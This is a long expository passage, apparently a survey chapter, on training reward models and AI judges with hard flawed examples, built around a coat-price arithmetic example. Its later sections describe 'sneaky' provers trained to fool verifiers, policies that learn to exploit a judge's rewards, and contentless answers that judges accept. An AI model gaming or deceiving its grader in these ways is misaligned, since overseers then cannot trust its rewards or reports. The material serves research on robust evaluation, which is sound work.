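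Evidence from test sets suggests that wrong labels are common among the items that good graders appear to get wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared JEV, a cheap judge that returns label probabilities without any text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models. In a 990-item subset, one of the researchers re-judged every item on which JEV or GPT-6 had disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. The subset included 240 answers from HaluEval, which tests whether an answer agrees with the evidence supplied. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 of these answers, and in 24 of those cases the evidence did not support the label. Of these 24 answers, 23 had been labelled as hallucinations although the evidence supported them.

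The other test sets were less clear-cut. In JudgeBench, which covers difficult questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, both judges missed 15 items. Human reviewers confirmed the label on four, agreed with the judges on one and reached no clear verdict on ten. The reviewers were members of the team, and their small audit covered only disputed items apart from 20 controls, so it does not give an overall error rate. It does show that the items a strong grader finds hard and the items that are mislabelled can overlap heavily.

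A developer could discard pairs that the grader ranks the wrong way round. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) does this on the grounds that such pairs are usually too difficult to learn from reliably, and introduces the remaining pairs from easy to hard. This rule would remove the pair with the reversed label, whose margin is −5, but might not remove the tax-first pair, whose margin is around 0. It would also discard correctly labelled pairs that the grader misranks, which are the ones the grader most needs to learn from. The margin alone doesn't show whether the grader or the label is wrong, so a developer who wants to keep the hardest examples needs an independent check on them.

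### Good answers to a slightly different question

A model asked to write a bad answer often writes one that is obviously bad. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this by asking for a good answer to the wrong question. Their method, developed at Meta, trains a judge without any human preference labels:

1. A language model answers a user's question as well as it can.
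2. The model writes a closely related question with a different meaning and answers that one well. The second answer becomes the inferior answer to the original question.
3. The judge being trained compares the two answers up to 15 times. The researchers keep one judgment that picks the intended winner, chosen at random, and discard the pair if there is none.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the judgments they kept, then use the improved judge to repeat the third step.

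For the coat problem, the altered question might ask for the price before tax. A calculation of $60 would then be the inferior answer. Its prose would be clear and its arithmetic correct, so the judge would have to compare it with what the user asked to find the flaw.

After training on about 20,000 questions, with answers to altered questions as the flawed examples, the judge scored 83.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark in which graders pick the better of two answers. When the researchers instead prompted a model to write bad answers to the same questions directly, the judge scored 80.7%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model they started from, scored 75.4%, so both kinds of flawed answer helped. The three-point gap between the two kinds is larger than the variation among what appear to be equivalent one-round runs, which scored between 83.5% and 83.9%. But the researchers did not measure how hard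 the pairs in either set were to judge. The answers to altered questions may have worked better because they were closer to correct, better written, or more like the test.

The results by category support the last explanation:

| RewardBench category | Original model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
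| Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 81.0 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 87.5 | 88.3 |

The judge's score on hard chat rose by 25 points over five rounds and its score on reasoning by only 2.5, even though all the training questions came from a category that the researchers had labelled "reasoning". Most of RewardBench's hard chat pairs come from a collection called LLMBar. Li and colleagues explain that in some of these pairs the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction, which is almost the same construction that the judge had trained on. There was also room to improve on reasoning, since GPT-4 scored 86.9% there. Training on answers to similar questions teaches a judge to check whether an answer addresses the question asked. These answers contain no false steps, so the judge gets little practice in finding them.

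A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained a judge for one round on grade-school mathematics, pairing a sampled solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. Training on these natural errors raised the reasoning score to 83.0%, compared with 81.6% for altered questions, but left the hard chat score unchanged at 58.8%, compared with 70.6% for altered questions. The two sets used different questions, so the 1.4-point difference in reasoning is weak evidence, but the difference in hard chat is much clearer. The type of flaw seems to have mattered at least as much as its subtlety.

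The method can also produce mislabelled pairs. Suppose the altered coat question has the shop add the tax first and then take 25% off. The tax-first solution is a good answer to that question, but it is also a sound answer to the original. Requiring one favourable judgment in 15 does little to remove such a pair. A judge that sees no difference and picks at random would miss the intended winner all 15 times in only about one case in 33,000. Even if the label is reversed and the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, the pair is kept in 79% of cases. The researchers would then train the judge on a mistaken argument. They do not report how often this happened.

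### Convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues sampled naturally flawed solutions and chose which to label, rather than writing subtly flawed ones themselves. For most of PRM800K, the step labels used to train their process reward model, they looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current grader scored highly but whose final answer was wrong.

If a grader gives every step of the near miss a high probability of being correct, it must be mistaken about at least one of them, because the final answer of $68 is wrong. The answer check shows that there is an error, and a person then finds it. Solutions with obvious errors would have taken up the labellers' time with steps that the grader could already judge.

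The researchers collected about 5% of the labels in a first phase, in which people compared alternative next steps. The second phase had ten rounds. In each, a model generated solutions, the current grader ranked them, and people labelled the highest-ranked wrong ones up to the first flawed step. After each round, the researchers retrained the grader on all the labels collected so far. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because one might have biased them against other methods. Before starting, labellers had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

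Only 14.2% of the solutions in the resulting dataset are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are labeled correct, because a convincing wrong solution usually begins with several sound steps. Flawed solutions with correct final answers, such as the lucky coat solution, are rare by design because the selection rule never picks them, however convincing they look.

This procedure handles the labelling problem better than constructing pairs does. The answer check and the grader only filter the solutions, and a person then judges which steps are wrong. If an error in the answer key lets a sound solution through, the labeller can mark every step correct. In a constructed pair, the label comes from how the developer made the flawed answer, and a person may never check it.

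Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing convincing wrong answers made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient, but the estimate comes from a small-scale experiment. Human labels were too expensive for a full-scale comparison, so the large process reward model labelled the solutions instead. The graders were based on models pre-trained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4. A small selector, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. The researchers also trained graders on randomly chosen solutions, fitted a line to each group's performance against dataset size, and calculated the 2.6 from the two slopes.

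The estimate supports choosing hard examples, with some reservations. The selected sets differed from the random ones in their share of wrong solutions as well as in difficulty, so that share may explain part of the gain. The largest selected set fell slightly below its trend line, perhaps because taking 200 of the 1,000 available solutions left too little variety. The researchers also tried retraining the selector during the process, as they had done for PRM800K, which is the closest the paper comes to adjusting the examples as the grader improves. The training became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the graders were no better than before.

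### Difficulty assumed and difficulty measured

Two projects from 2026 use hard flawed examples without testing whether their difficulty helps. The first is Plan-RewardBench, which Wang, Hu and colleagues built to test graders on the work of AI agents (*Aligning Agents via Planning*, 2026). It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the results. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models, 8% contain errors planted by rules, and 22% contain small edits made by a language model.

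For the small edits, the researchers start from a top-scoring trajectory. A model changes only the text the agent shows the user and leaves the recorded tool calls and results unchanged. It introduces one fault, such as following a budget that the user has since changed, and keeps the style similar. To reject the edited trajectory, a grader has to compare what the agent claims with what happened.

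A panel of language-model judges scores every trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers call a pair hard if the two scores differ by one point and easy if they differ by two or more. They discard cases that remain ambiguous after a second review, and a separate check must confirm which trajectory is better. Human annotators agreed well on a sample, though less on complex planning than on safety. The best grader tested, Qwen-Plus, averaged only 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing.

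Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest training graders on such pairs in order of increasing difficulty. But they did not train a grader or report accuracy separately for hard and easy pairs. They did show that the benchmark measures something useful. When graders chose the best of four attempts at a different set of tool-use tasks, Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1%, compared with 49.3% for random choices. A grader that had performed near chance on the benchmark reached only 49.4%.

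The second construction is contrastive pointwise mutual information, by Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. It uses wrong final answers to label the steps of existing solutions, so the grader in training never sees the wrong answers themselves. For each step s in a solution to problem q, a language model computes

reward(s) = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over wrong answers W of [log p(W | q, s) − log p(W | q)]

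The first bracket measures how much the step raises the probability of the correct answer, A. The second does the same for the wrong answers. Suppose the model initially gives $66 a probability of 0.4 and $68 a probability of 0.2. After the step 80 × 0.75 = 60, these become 0.8 and 0.1, so the reward is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.4. If the step instead combines the percentages, as in the near miss, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the reward is about −2.8. The researchers rescale these rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and train a process reward model on them.

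The researchers call the wrong answers "hard negatives" and sample four for each problem from the model itself, since its own mistakes should be plausible. When a problem is so easy that the model keeps getting it right, they make wrong answers by rule, such as by swapping an operator or changing a sign. On ProcessBench, graders trained with both brackets scored 39.5, compared with 15.5 when the wrong answers were left out. The paper's main results list 34.6 for what seems to be the same method, which is still a large improvement.

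This experiment tests whether to include wrong answers at all. Lee and colleagues also varied the number of wrong answers and found only small differences between using one, two and four. Using one gave the best accuracy when the grader chose among solutions to competition problems. They attribute this to concentrating on the single hardest wrong answer, but that is a conjecture because they did not compare plausible wrong answers with implausible ones. For the same reason, the experiment does not show that an answer of $68 is more useful here than one of $6,600, though it may well be.

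*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) provides a cleaner test from a neighbouring field. It trains a model to place related texts close together in a space. Each training example contains an anchor text, a second text that belongs near it and a third that belongs further away. The researchers kept the same 2,000 anchors and changed how many words the third text shared with the anchor. The average overlap was 0.12 in the easy version, so the model could reject the third text by its vocabulary, and 0.70 in the hard version. Training on the hard version instead of the easy one raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.9% on hard test cases and from 64.3% to 66.8% on natural ones.

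This is direct evidence that difficulty matters, because the number of examples and the share of texts to reject stayed the same. However, the model does not grade reasoning. The gain on natural cases was also only about a third of the gain on cases built like the training set, so a developer who tested only on near misses would overestimate the benefit of training on them.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. The researchers sorted pairs of answers from a public collection into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings, then trained a separate model on 5,000 pairs from each group. Pairs with large gaps produced the best model and pairs with small gaps the worst. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which uses a loss of the same form as the pairwise loss but trains the model that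 writes the answers, without a separate grader.

The two findings are compatible. In the embedding experiment, the third text was much like the anchor, but it was clear where it belonged. A language model assigned the ratings, and a small gap between them may mean either that a clear flaw is hard to see or that neither answer is really better. The near-miss coat solution would make a good training example because its error is definite. Two sound solutions that a rater happened to score 7 and 8 would make a poor one, although both pairs count as "hard". A flawed example should therefore look almost correct but contain an indisputable error.

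### Subtle errors with style held fixed

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench because earlier tests often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. A grader can do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, the same model usually wrote both answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong solution. For chat, they prompted it to plant factual errors in correct answers, and people verified the results.

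Each answer also comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing answers in the same style tests whether the grader detects the error. In the hard condition, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one, so a grader that favors length or formatting will choose it.

| Grader | Tested by | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 74.7% | 46.6% |
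| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues, 2026 | not reported | 70.6% |
| JEV | Li and colleagues, 2026 | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Li and colleagues, 2026 | 91.8% | 90.1% |

The Llama-based Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024. But when style favoured the wrong answer, it was right on only 28.4% of mathematics pairs and 30.7% of code pairs, which is worse than guessing. The 2026 results come from a sample of 500 prompts, so the comparison across years is approximate, but GPT-6's improvement is far too large for sampling to explain. GPT-6 also loses less than two points when the wrong answer is more elaborate. Li and colleagues did not audit RM-Bench's labels, so some of GPT-6's remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

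GPT-6 also did well on mathematics and code, which had been hard for the earlier reward models. In the same-style condition it was right on 96.3% of mathematics pairs and 90.0% of code pairs, compared with 86.8% of chat pairs. JEV matched it on chat but trailed by about 16 points on mathematics and 17 on code, where a judge often has to solve the problem itself. GPT-6's scores don't show whether subtle training examples caused the improvement, because GPT-6 is also far better at solving the problems than the 2024 models were.

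Small reward models, which use little enough compute to score millions of answers during training, have improved less. The newer Skywork model scored 94.0% on RewardBench, slightly above GPT-6's 92.5%, but fell nearly 20 points behind it on RM-Bench's hard condition. That weakness may matter in use. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench and how well language models trained on their scores performed on mathematics, code and safety tasks. For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, since the comparison used only four reward models.

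## What happens when flawed examples come from a model rewarded for fooling the grader?

A grader learns less from a fixed set of near misses as it gets better at rejecting them. To keep the examples hard, a developer can train a second model, a generator, to write flawed work that the current grader accepts. Once the grader catches one kind of mistake, the generator stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. OpenAI's contractors did something similar by hand when they planted bugs for CriticGPT and checked that a critic had missed them. A generator can replace the contractors only if the developer has an automatic way to confirm that the work it writes is flawed.

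### A game over a single step

*SPC*, or Self-Play Critic (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds such a contest around single steps of mathematics solutions. The generator and the critic start as copies of the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before the contest, each is trained for its role on supervised examples based on PRM800K. The generator's examples are 13,000 cases of a correct step turned into an incorrect one, with GPT-4 choosing one of five error types for each: faulty logic, miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. The critic's examples are about 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts match the human labels.

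A game then runs as follows:

1. A solver, one of three language models, writes a solution that reaches the right answer.
2. The generator picks an error type and rewrites one step of the solution.
3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the rewrite. The rewrite counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite.
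4. If the rewrite passes this test, the critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and writes a short critique ending in a verdict.
5. If the critic calls the step incorrect, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are reversed. The generator also gets −1 for a rewrite that fails the test.

In the coat problem, the generator might replace 80 × 0.75 = 60 with "25% off and 10% on make 15% off". Suppose the solver reaches $66 in seven of eight attempts from the original step and in none from the rewrite, after which it always calculates 80 × 0.85. The rewrite then counts as wrong, and the critic has to flag it to win.

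The researchers collect a batch of games before updating either model. They mix sound steps into the critic's batch so that the critic cannot do well by rejecting everything. The generator's batch has equal numbers of rewrites that failed the test, rewrites that passed but did not fool the critic, and rewrites that passed and fooled the critic.

### What the test of wrongness can miss

The test measures a step's effect on the solver, which only roughly indicates whether the step is true. If the solver corrects a false statement even once, the rewrite fails the test. The generator therefore loses reward for writing real errors that a solver can repair, and the critic never trains on them. Current reasoning models repair many of their own errors, so this could exclude many natural mistakes. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses such errors to train a solver.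 The same model corrupts a passage of its own reasoning and learns to recover from the corruption.

A true statement can also pass the test if it doesn't help the solver. About 90% of the training data comes from problems that the solver gets right in only one or two of four attempts. Suppose the original step contains a useful idea, and the generator replaces it with something true but unhelpful. The solver might return to its usual success rate of, say, 25%. Four continuations would then all fail by chance 32% of the time, and the game would label a true step wrong. With 16 continuations, this would happen only 1% of the time. If the critic correctly accepts such a step, it gets −1 and the generator gets +1, so the generator has an incentive to produce more of them.

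Labels for sound steps have a similar weakness because they come from solutions with correct final answers. A step from the lucky coat solution could enter the critic's training data labeled as sound.

The generator still needs the test. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained it only on rewrites that had already passed, so it was never penalised for harmless ones. Afterwards, 12.1% of its rewrites passed, compared with 21.5% before any game. With the penalty restored, 33.6% passed after two rounds, which still left about two-thirds unusable.

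### Gains over two rounds

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors from ProcessBench, but simplified the original task. The critic saw a single step and the steps before it, and decided whether that step was correct. Half of the 3,400 steps were flawed, so guessing would score 50%. The critic scored 70.8% before the games, 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The reasoning model that had supplied its first critiques scored 75.2%.

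Most of the seven-point gain cannot come from the generator's reward for fooling the critic, because the flawed steps in the first round came from the generator before it had received any such reward. The six-point gain in that round must therefore come from the critic's practice on planted errors, with rewards for correct verdicts. Only the second round added steps from a generator that had been rewarded for fooling the critic, and the gain was 0.9 points. On 3,400 steps, a difference that small could be chance.

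Pairing the critic's practice critiques also helped. The researchers had the critic write four critiques of each flawed step, then paired one that reached the right verdict with one that did not. Training on these pairs gave the 76.8%, compared with 75.0% for unpaired critiques. Both critiques in a pair address the same step of the same problem, so the difference in reward can only come from the critiques. With unpaired data, the difficulty of the problem can also influence which critiques earn rewards. Pairing also leaves out steps whose flaws the critic always or never catches.

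Results on two other test sets show that a rising average can conceal a loss. PRM800K's steps come from an OpenAI model's short solutions, and DeltaBench's come from the long solutions of reasoning models. The table gives the share of steps of each kind that the critic judged correctly:

| Critic | PRM800K, sound | PRM800K, flawed | DeltaBench, sound | DeltaBench, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
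| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, the critic's average accuracy across flawed and sound steps rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of flawed steps it missed also rose, from 36% before the games to 47% after them. Its accuracy on sound steps improved by twice as much as its accuracy on flawed steps fell, so it got better at telling them apart. Still, a developer who wanted it to find mistakes in long reasoning would have been better off with the untrained version.

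The first round also made the critic stricter on PRM800K and more lenient on DeltaBench. The game rewards correct verdicts on its own mixture of steps, all from short solutions, and this evidently does not determine how strict the critic will be on other kinds of work.

### When one side keeps winning

After the first round, the critic had improved more than the generator. When the two played again, the generator won only 13.2% of the games. Chen and colleagues then trained the critic further on the data from both rounds, but its ProcessBench accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%.

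They then matched the improved generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on the games from both rounds produced the critic that scored 77.7%. The researchers compare this to chess players, who learn most from opponents of similar strength.

The two runs differed in more than the closeness of the match. The successful run restarted from the original critic, whereas the failed one appears to have continued from the critic already trained on the first round's data. The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the failure, and seeing the same examples again could have produced it. In the successful run, the critic also learned only from critiques it had written itself, while the failed run used critiques from two versions of the critic. A cleaner experiment would keep the starting model and the amount of data fixed and vary only how often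 the generator wins.

Mislabelled steps offer another explanation, which the researchers did not test. The same generator played in both matches. Suppose 5% of the rewrites that passed the test were sound, and both critics correctly accepted them. These mislabelled steps would make up about 15% of the generator's wins in the closer match but 38% in the one-sided match. Training on them would teach the critic to reject sound steps.

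### Rewarding an error that gets caught

In Chen and colleagues' game, the generator gets −1 both when it fails to write an error and when the critic catches the error it wrote. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) separates the two cases. Its generator gets −1 for a step that is still correct, 0 for an error that the grader catches, and +1 for an error that the grader accepts. The generator therefore still has a reason to write real errors when the grader is strong.

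They also test for wrongness differently, using a program that compares the rewritten step with a reference solution on overall similarity, nouns and numbers, and the order of operations. This takes much less compute than running a solver many times, and it can catch errors that a solver would repair. But the comparison could mark the tax-first coat solution as wrong because it multiplies in a different order. The generator could then earn +1 for a sound step that the grader was right to accept.

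Training two opponents together can also go round in circles. The generator may switch to a new kind of error, wait for the grader to forget the old kind, and switch back. To prevent this, the researchers draw the grader's flawed steps from past as well as current versions of the generator, and make up the other half of its training data with correct steps from reference solutions. They also add a bonus for varied output and change how both models update their parameters. If z stands for the parameters of both models, F(z) for the direction of change and η for the step size, the update is

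z_next = z − η [2F(z) − F(z_previous)]

An ordinary update uses only F(z). The extra term, F(z) − F(z_previous), is the latest change in direction, and including it damps the circling. The researchers prove that this method converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but they do not claim that training real neural networks reaches one.

Juneja and colleagues used the grader to guide four solvers on five sets of problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, which learned from solutions found by a search, but an equally weighted average of their individual scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. A model trained with the grader's scores as rewards reached 86.8% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 83.0% for the earlier grader's scores and 80.0% for an answer check.

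The benefit depended on keeping the game stable. With one of the solvers, the full method averaged about 85% accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Without the variety bonus and the modified update, the average fell to about 78%, below the 81% that the earlier grader achieved without an opponent.

The generator's mistakes became subtler. On a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces, and later took a plain average of probabilities that needed weighting. But the finished grader repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that applied a test for alternating series to a series that does not alternate. The researchers suspect that the generator was too weak to write such errors, in which case the grader would have had little chance to learn to spot them. Consistent with this, replacing the generator with a larger model helped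 more than replacing the grader. However, the larger model came from an older family, so size was not the only difference.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In an earlier game, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a different aim. They wanted a strong model to write solutions that people could check, and they used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Depending on its prompt, the strong model, called the prover, played a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that a grader rated convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the grader rated convincing. The grader, called the verifier, was a much smaller model, typically pre-trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

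In each round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier with a version of the pairwise loss. The training data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, drawn from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The researchers then trained the prover against this verifier. Solutions that fooled one verifier became training data for the next, so the sneaky prover had to find new tricks.

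The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate attackers against verifiers from different rounds, some with rewards that the game had not used. The attackers generally needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 training steps against those from any round after the first. This is better evidence that training against an opponent helps than Chen and colleagues' second round, but the attacks tested resistance to deliberate deception, not accuracy on natural errors.

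The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, apparently because the verifier was too weak to check the work. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover of equal ability can more easily predict its mistakes. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

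A verifier can also learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution. The helpful prover is usually right and the sneaky one usually wrong, so any difference in their style predicts the label. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It succeeded almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. They attribute this partly to the reward, which penalised any solution that the verifier scored below average, whether it was right or wrong. This kept the sneaky prover's style close to the helpful one's. Under another reward, which prioritised correctness in the helpful role and incorrectness in the sneaky one, the roles stayed easy to tell apart and the verifiers did not steadily improve.

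The game made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and over the rounds they became more accurate on the helpful prover's work and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, though the latter result comes from a small pilot study with design flaws. But the helpful prover solved problems less accurately than a model trained only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved half as much, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as about 60% and 80%.

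Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of this loss of accuracy arose because the model's working and its explanation had to be the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two by training a solver for accuracy, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original game. They note that this version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score. Their models were small, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

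### When the opponent is the model in training

Ordinary reinforcement learning can train a model to fool its grader even if nobody sets up an adversarial game. A flawed solution that the grader accepts receives the same reward as a sound one, so training reinforces both.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a small judge to decide whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem matched a reference answer, and tested it on a fixed set of answers that a rule-based check had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But a model trained on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit it after about 450 updates. Rewards rose sharply, true accuracy fell and the training run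 collapsed. Even at its best point, the model averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original judge.

But another fine-tuned judge, trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no sign of exploitation in the same kind of training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the judge.

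Judges built on many different language models, including leading commercial ones, have rewarded answers with no content at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed. Their remedy was to add flawed examples of the same kind. They had a model write 20,000 solutions, cut each one off before it did any real work, and labelled the fragments wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, which they call a Master Reward Model. Other researchers had already trained the same base model on the 160,000 examples alone, which allows a direct comparison:

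| Training of the judge | Contentless answers accepted, average | Highest rate for any one answer and test set | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 contentless answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from the ordinary examples, and the contentless ones removed nearly all of the remaining false acceptances. The new judge's false acceptance rate was zero on four of the five test sets. On the fifth, a set of open-domain questions called NaturalReasoning, it averaged 0.7%, compared with 5.2% without the contentless examples. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data did worse there, at 3.6%.

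The last column of the table suggests that the new judge did not simply become harsher, which was a risk because all 20,000 extra examples are labelled "wrong". It shows kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 500 ordinary answers that the researchers judged themselves, the new judge's kappa was 0.90, almost the same as without the additions. If the judge had begun to reject correct answers, it would have agreed with the researchers less. Its accuracy on two public benchmarks also changed little, falling from 95.0% to 94.5% on one and rising from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder one.

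To a person, these fragments are nothing like near misses, but they were useful because judges accepted them. Zhao and colleagues measured false acceptance on a fixed list of ten contentless answers. None was in the training data, so the judge had learned something general about empty answers. But a model rewarded for fooling the judge could still look for a different weakness, and Huang and colleagues' results show that accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well a judge will withstand that search.

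### Training the generator and grader together

A developer can keep training a grader on the current output of the model it grades, rather than repairing it after someone finds a weakness. Several recent projects have done this and got better results with fresh examples. *V1* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to compare solutions. Training it to compare its own latest solutions gave better results on every benchmark than training it on solutions the base model had written in advance. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tests freezing the grader while the generator keeps learning. The frozen grader made more mistakes as the generator improved, and performance was lower on all five benchmarks than when both kept learning.

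Neither comparison shows that the generator should try to deceive the grader. In *V1*, the flawed solutions are natural errors by a model that is trying to solve the problem. The same is true of *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), despite its name. Its solver is rewarded for consistent steps and correct answers, and its grader for detecting errors. The method raised two small models' scores on a competition exam by 7.3 and 10.0 points, though the exam has only 30 problems. These results suggest that some of an adversarial game's benefit may come simply from keeping the examples up to date. To test this, researchers would need to compare a generator rewarded for fooling the grader with one that produces equally up-to-date errors without that reward.

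All these methods become riskier without an answer key. *CoVerRL* (2026) relies on majority voting among a model's own attempts, so if most attempts at the coat problem gave $68, that near miss would become the standard for correct work. To reduce this risk, the same model also acts as a grader and filters out common answers it judges wrong, but the error that produced those answers may also affect its grading. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) extends the adversarial game to false statements in ordinary text, which no program can reliably check. A frozen copy of the detector supplies the generator's reward, so the detector's mistakes can affect what the generator learns to write.

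Adding a second judge may not help much. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence that when a model trains against a judge that has no reference answer, the wrong answers that fool this judge also fool judges from other model families. It also warns that tests written by a generator share the generator's errors. If the generator treats percentages as additive, it will write a flawed solution to the coat problem and an answer key that agrees with it.

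## How does a grader learn to tell good criticism from bad?

Suppose two critics read the near-miss coat solution, which combines the percentages and arrives at $68. One points out that the tax applies to the reduced price, while the other wrongly claims that 80 × 0.85 is not 68. Both conclude that the solution is flawed, so a developer who rewards critics only for correct verdicts rewards them equally. Here the flawed example is the critique, which may invent an error, miss a real one, or argue persuasively for the wrong verdict.

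### When only the verdict earns a reward

When a verdict earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasons that came before it. This does little harm on sound work, because a critic that invents an error will usually call the work flawed and earn nothing. But on flawed work, even an invented error can lead to the correct verdict and earn the reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a critical weakness in training a critic of mathematical proofs. A judge that compares two answers can earn the reward even more easily, since it can pick the better one half the time by guessing, whatever reason it gives.

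Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often judges reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In the paper's example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies, but only because it uses bullet points. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On one test, 40.0% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, the judge was slightly more accurate, but that share rose to 46.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the share barely changed, from 45.8% to 44.6%. Training on verdicts alone therefore doesn't reliably improve a judge's reasons, though it doesn't always make them worse.

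A judge's bad reasons may do more damage when its verdicts are used to train another model. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on three tests. On the test above, one gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts and the other for 40.0%. A model trained on the second judge's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on the first judge's verdicts got much worse even as its rewards rose. The two judges also differed in size and training, so this comparison alone cannot show that the unsound reasons caused the decline.

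### Contrasting judgments of the same pair

One remedy is to show the judge good and bad judgments of the same two answers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) call their version Con-J in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 220,000 pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better one: 120,000 pairs in creative writing and 50,000 each in mathematics and code.

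The model judges each pair eight times. Judgments that pick the better answer count as good, and those that pick the worse one or reach no clear choice count as bad. Often all eight agree, which leaves no good and bad judgments to contrast. The researchers therefore also tell the model which answer is better, once truthfully and once falsely, and ask it to justify that choice. The false hint gives them an argument for the wrong answer whenever they need one. For example, if they tell the model that $68 beats the correct answer of $66, it might write that the $68 answer "handles both percentages efficiently in a single step".

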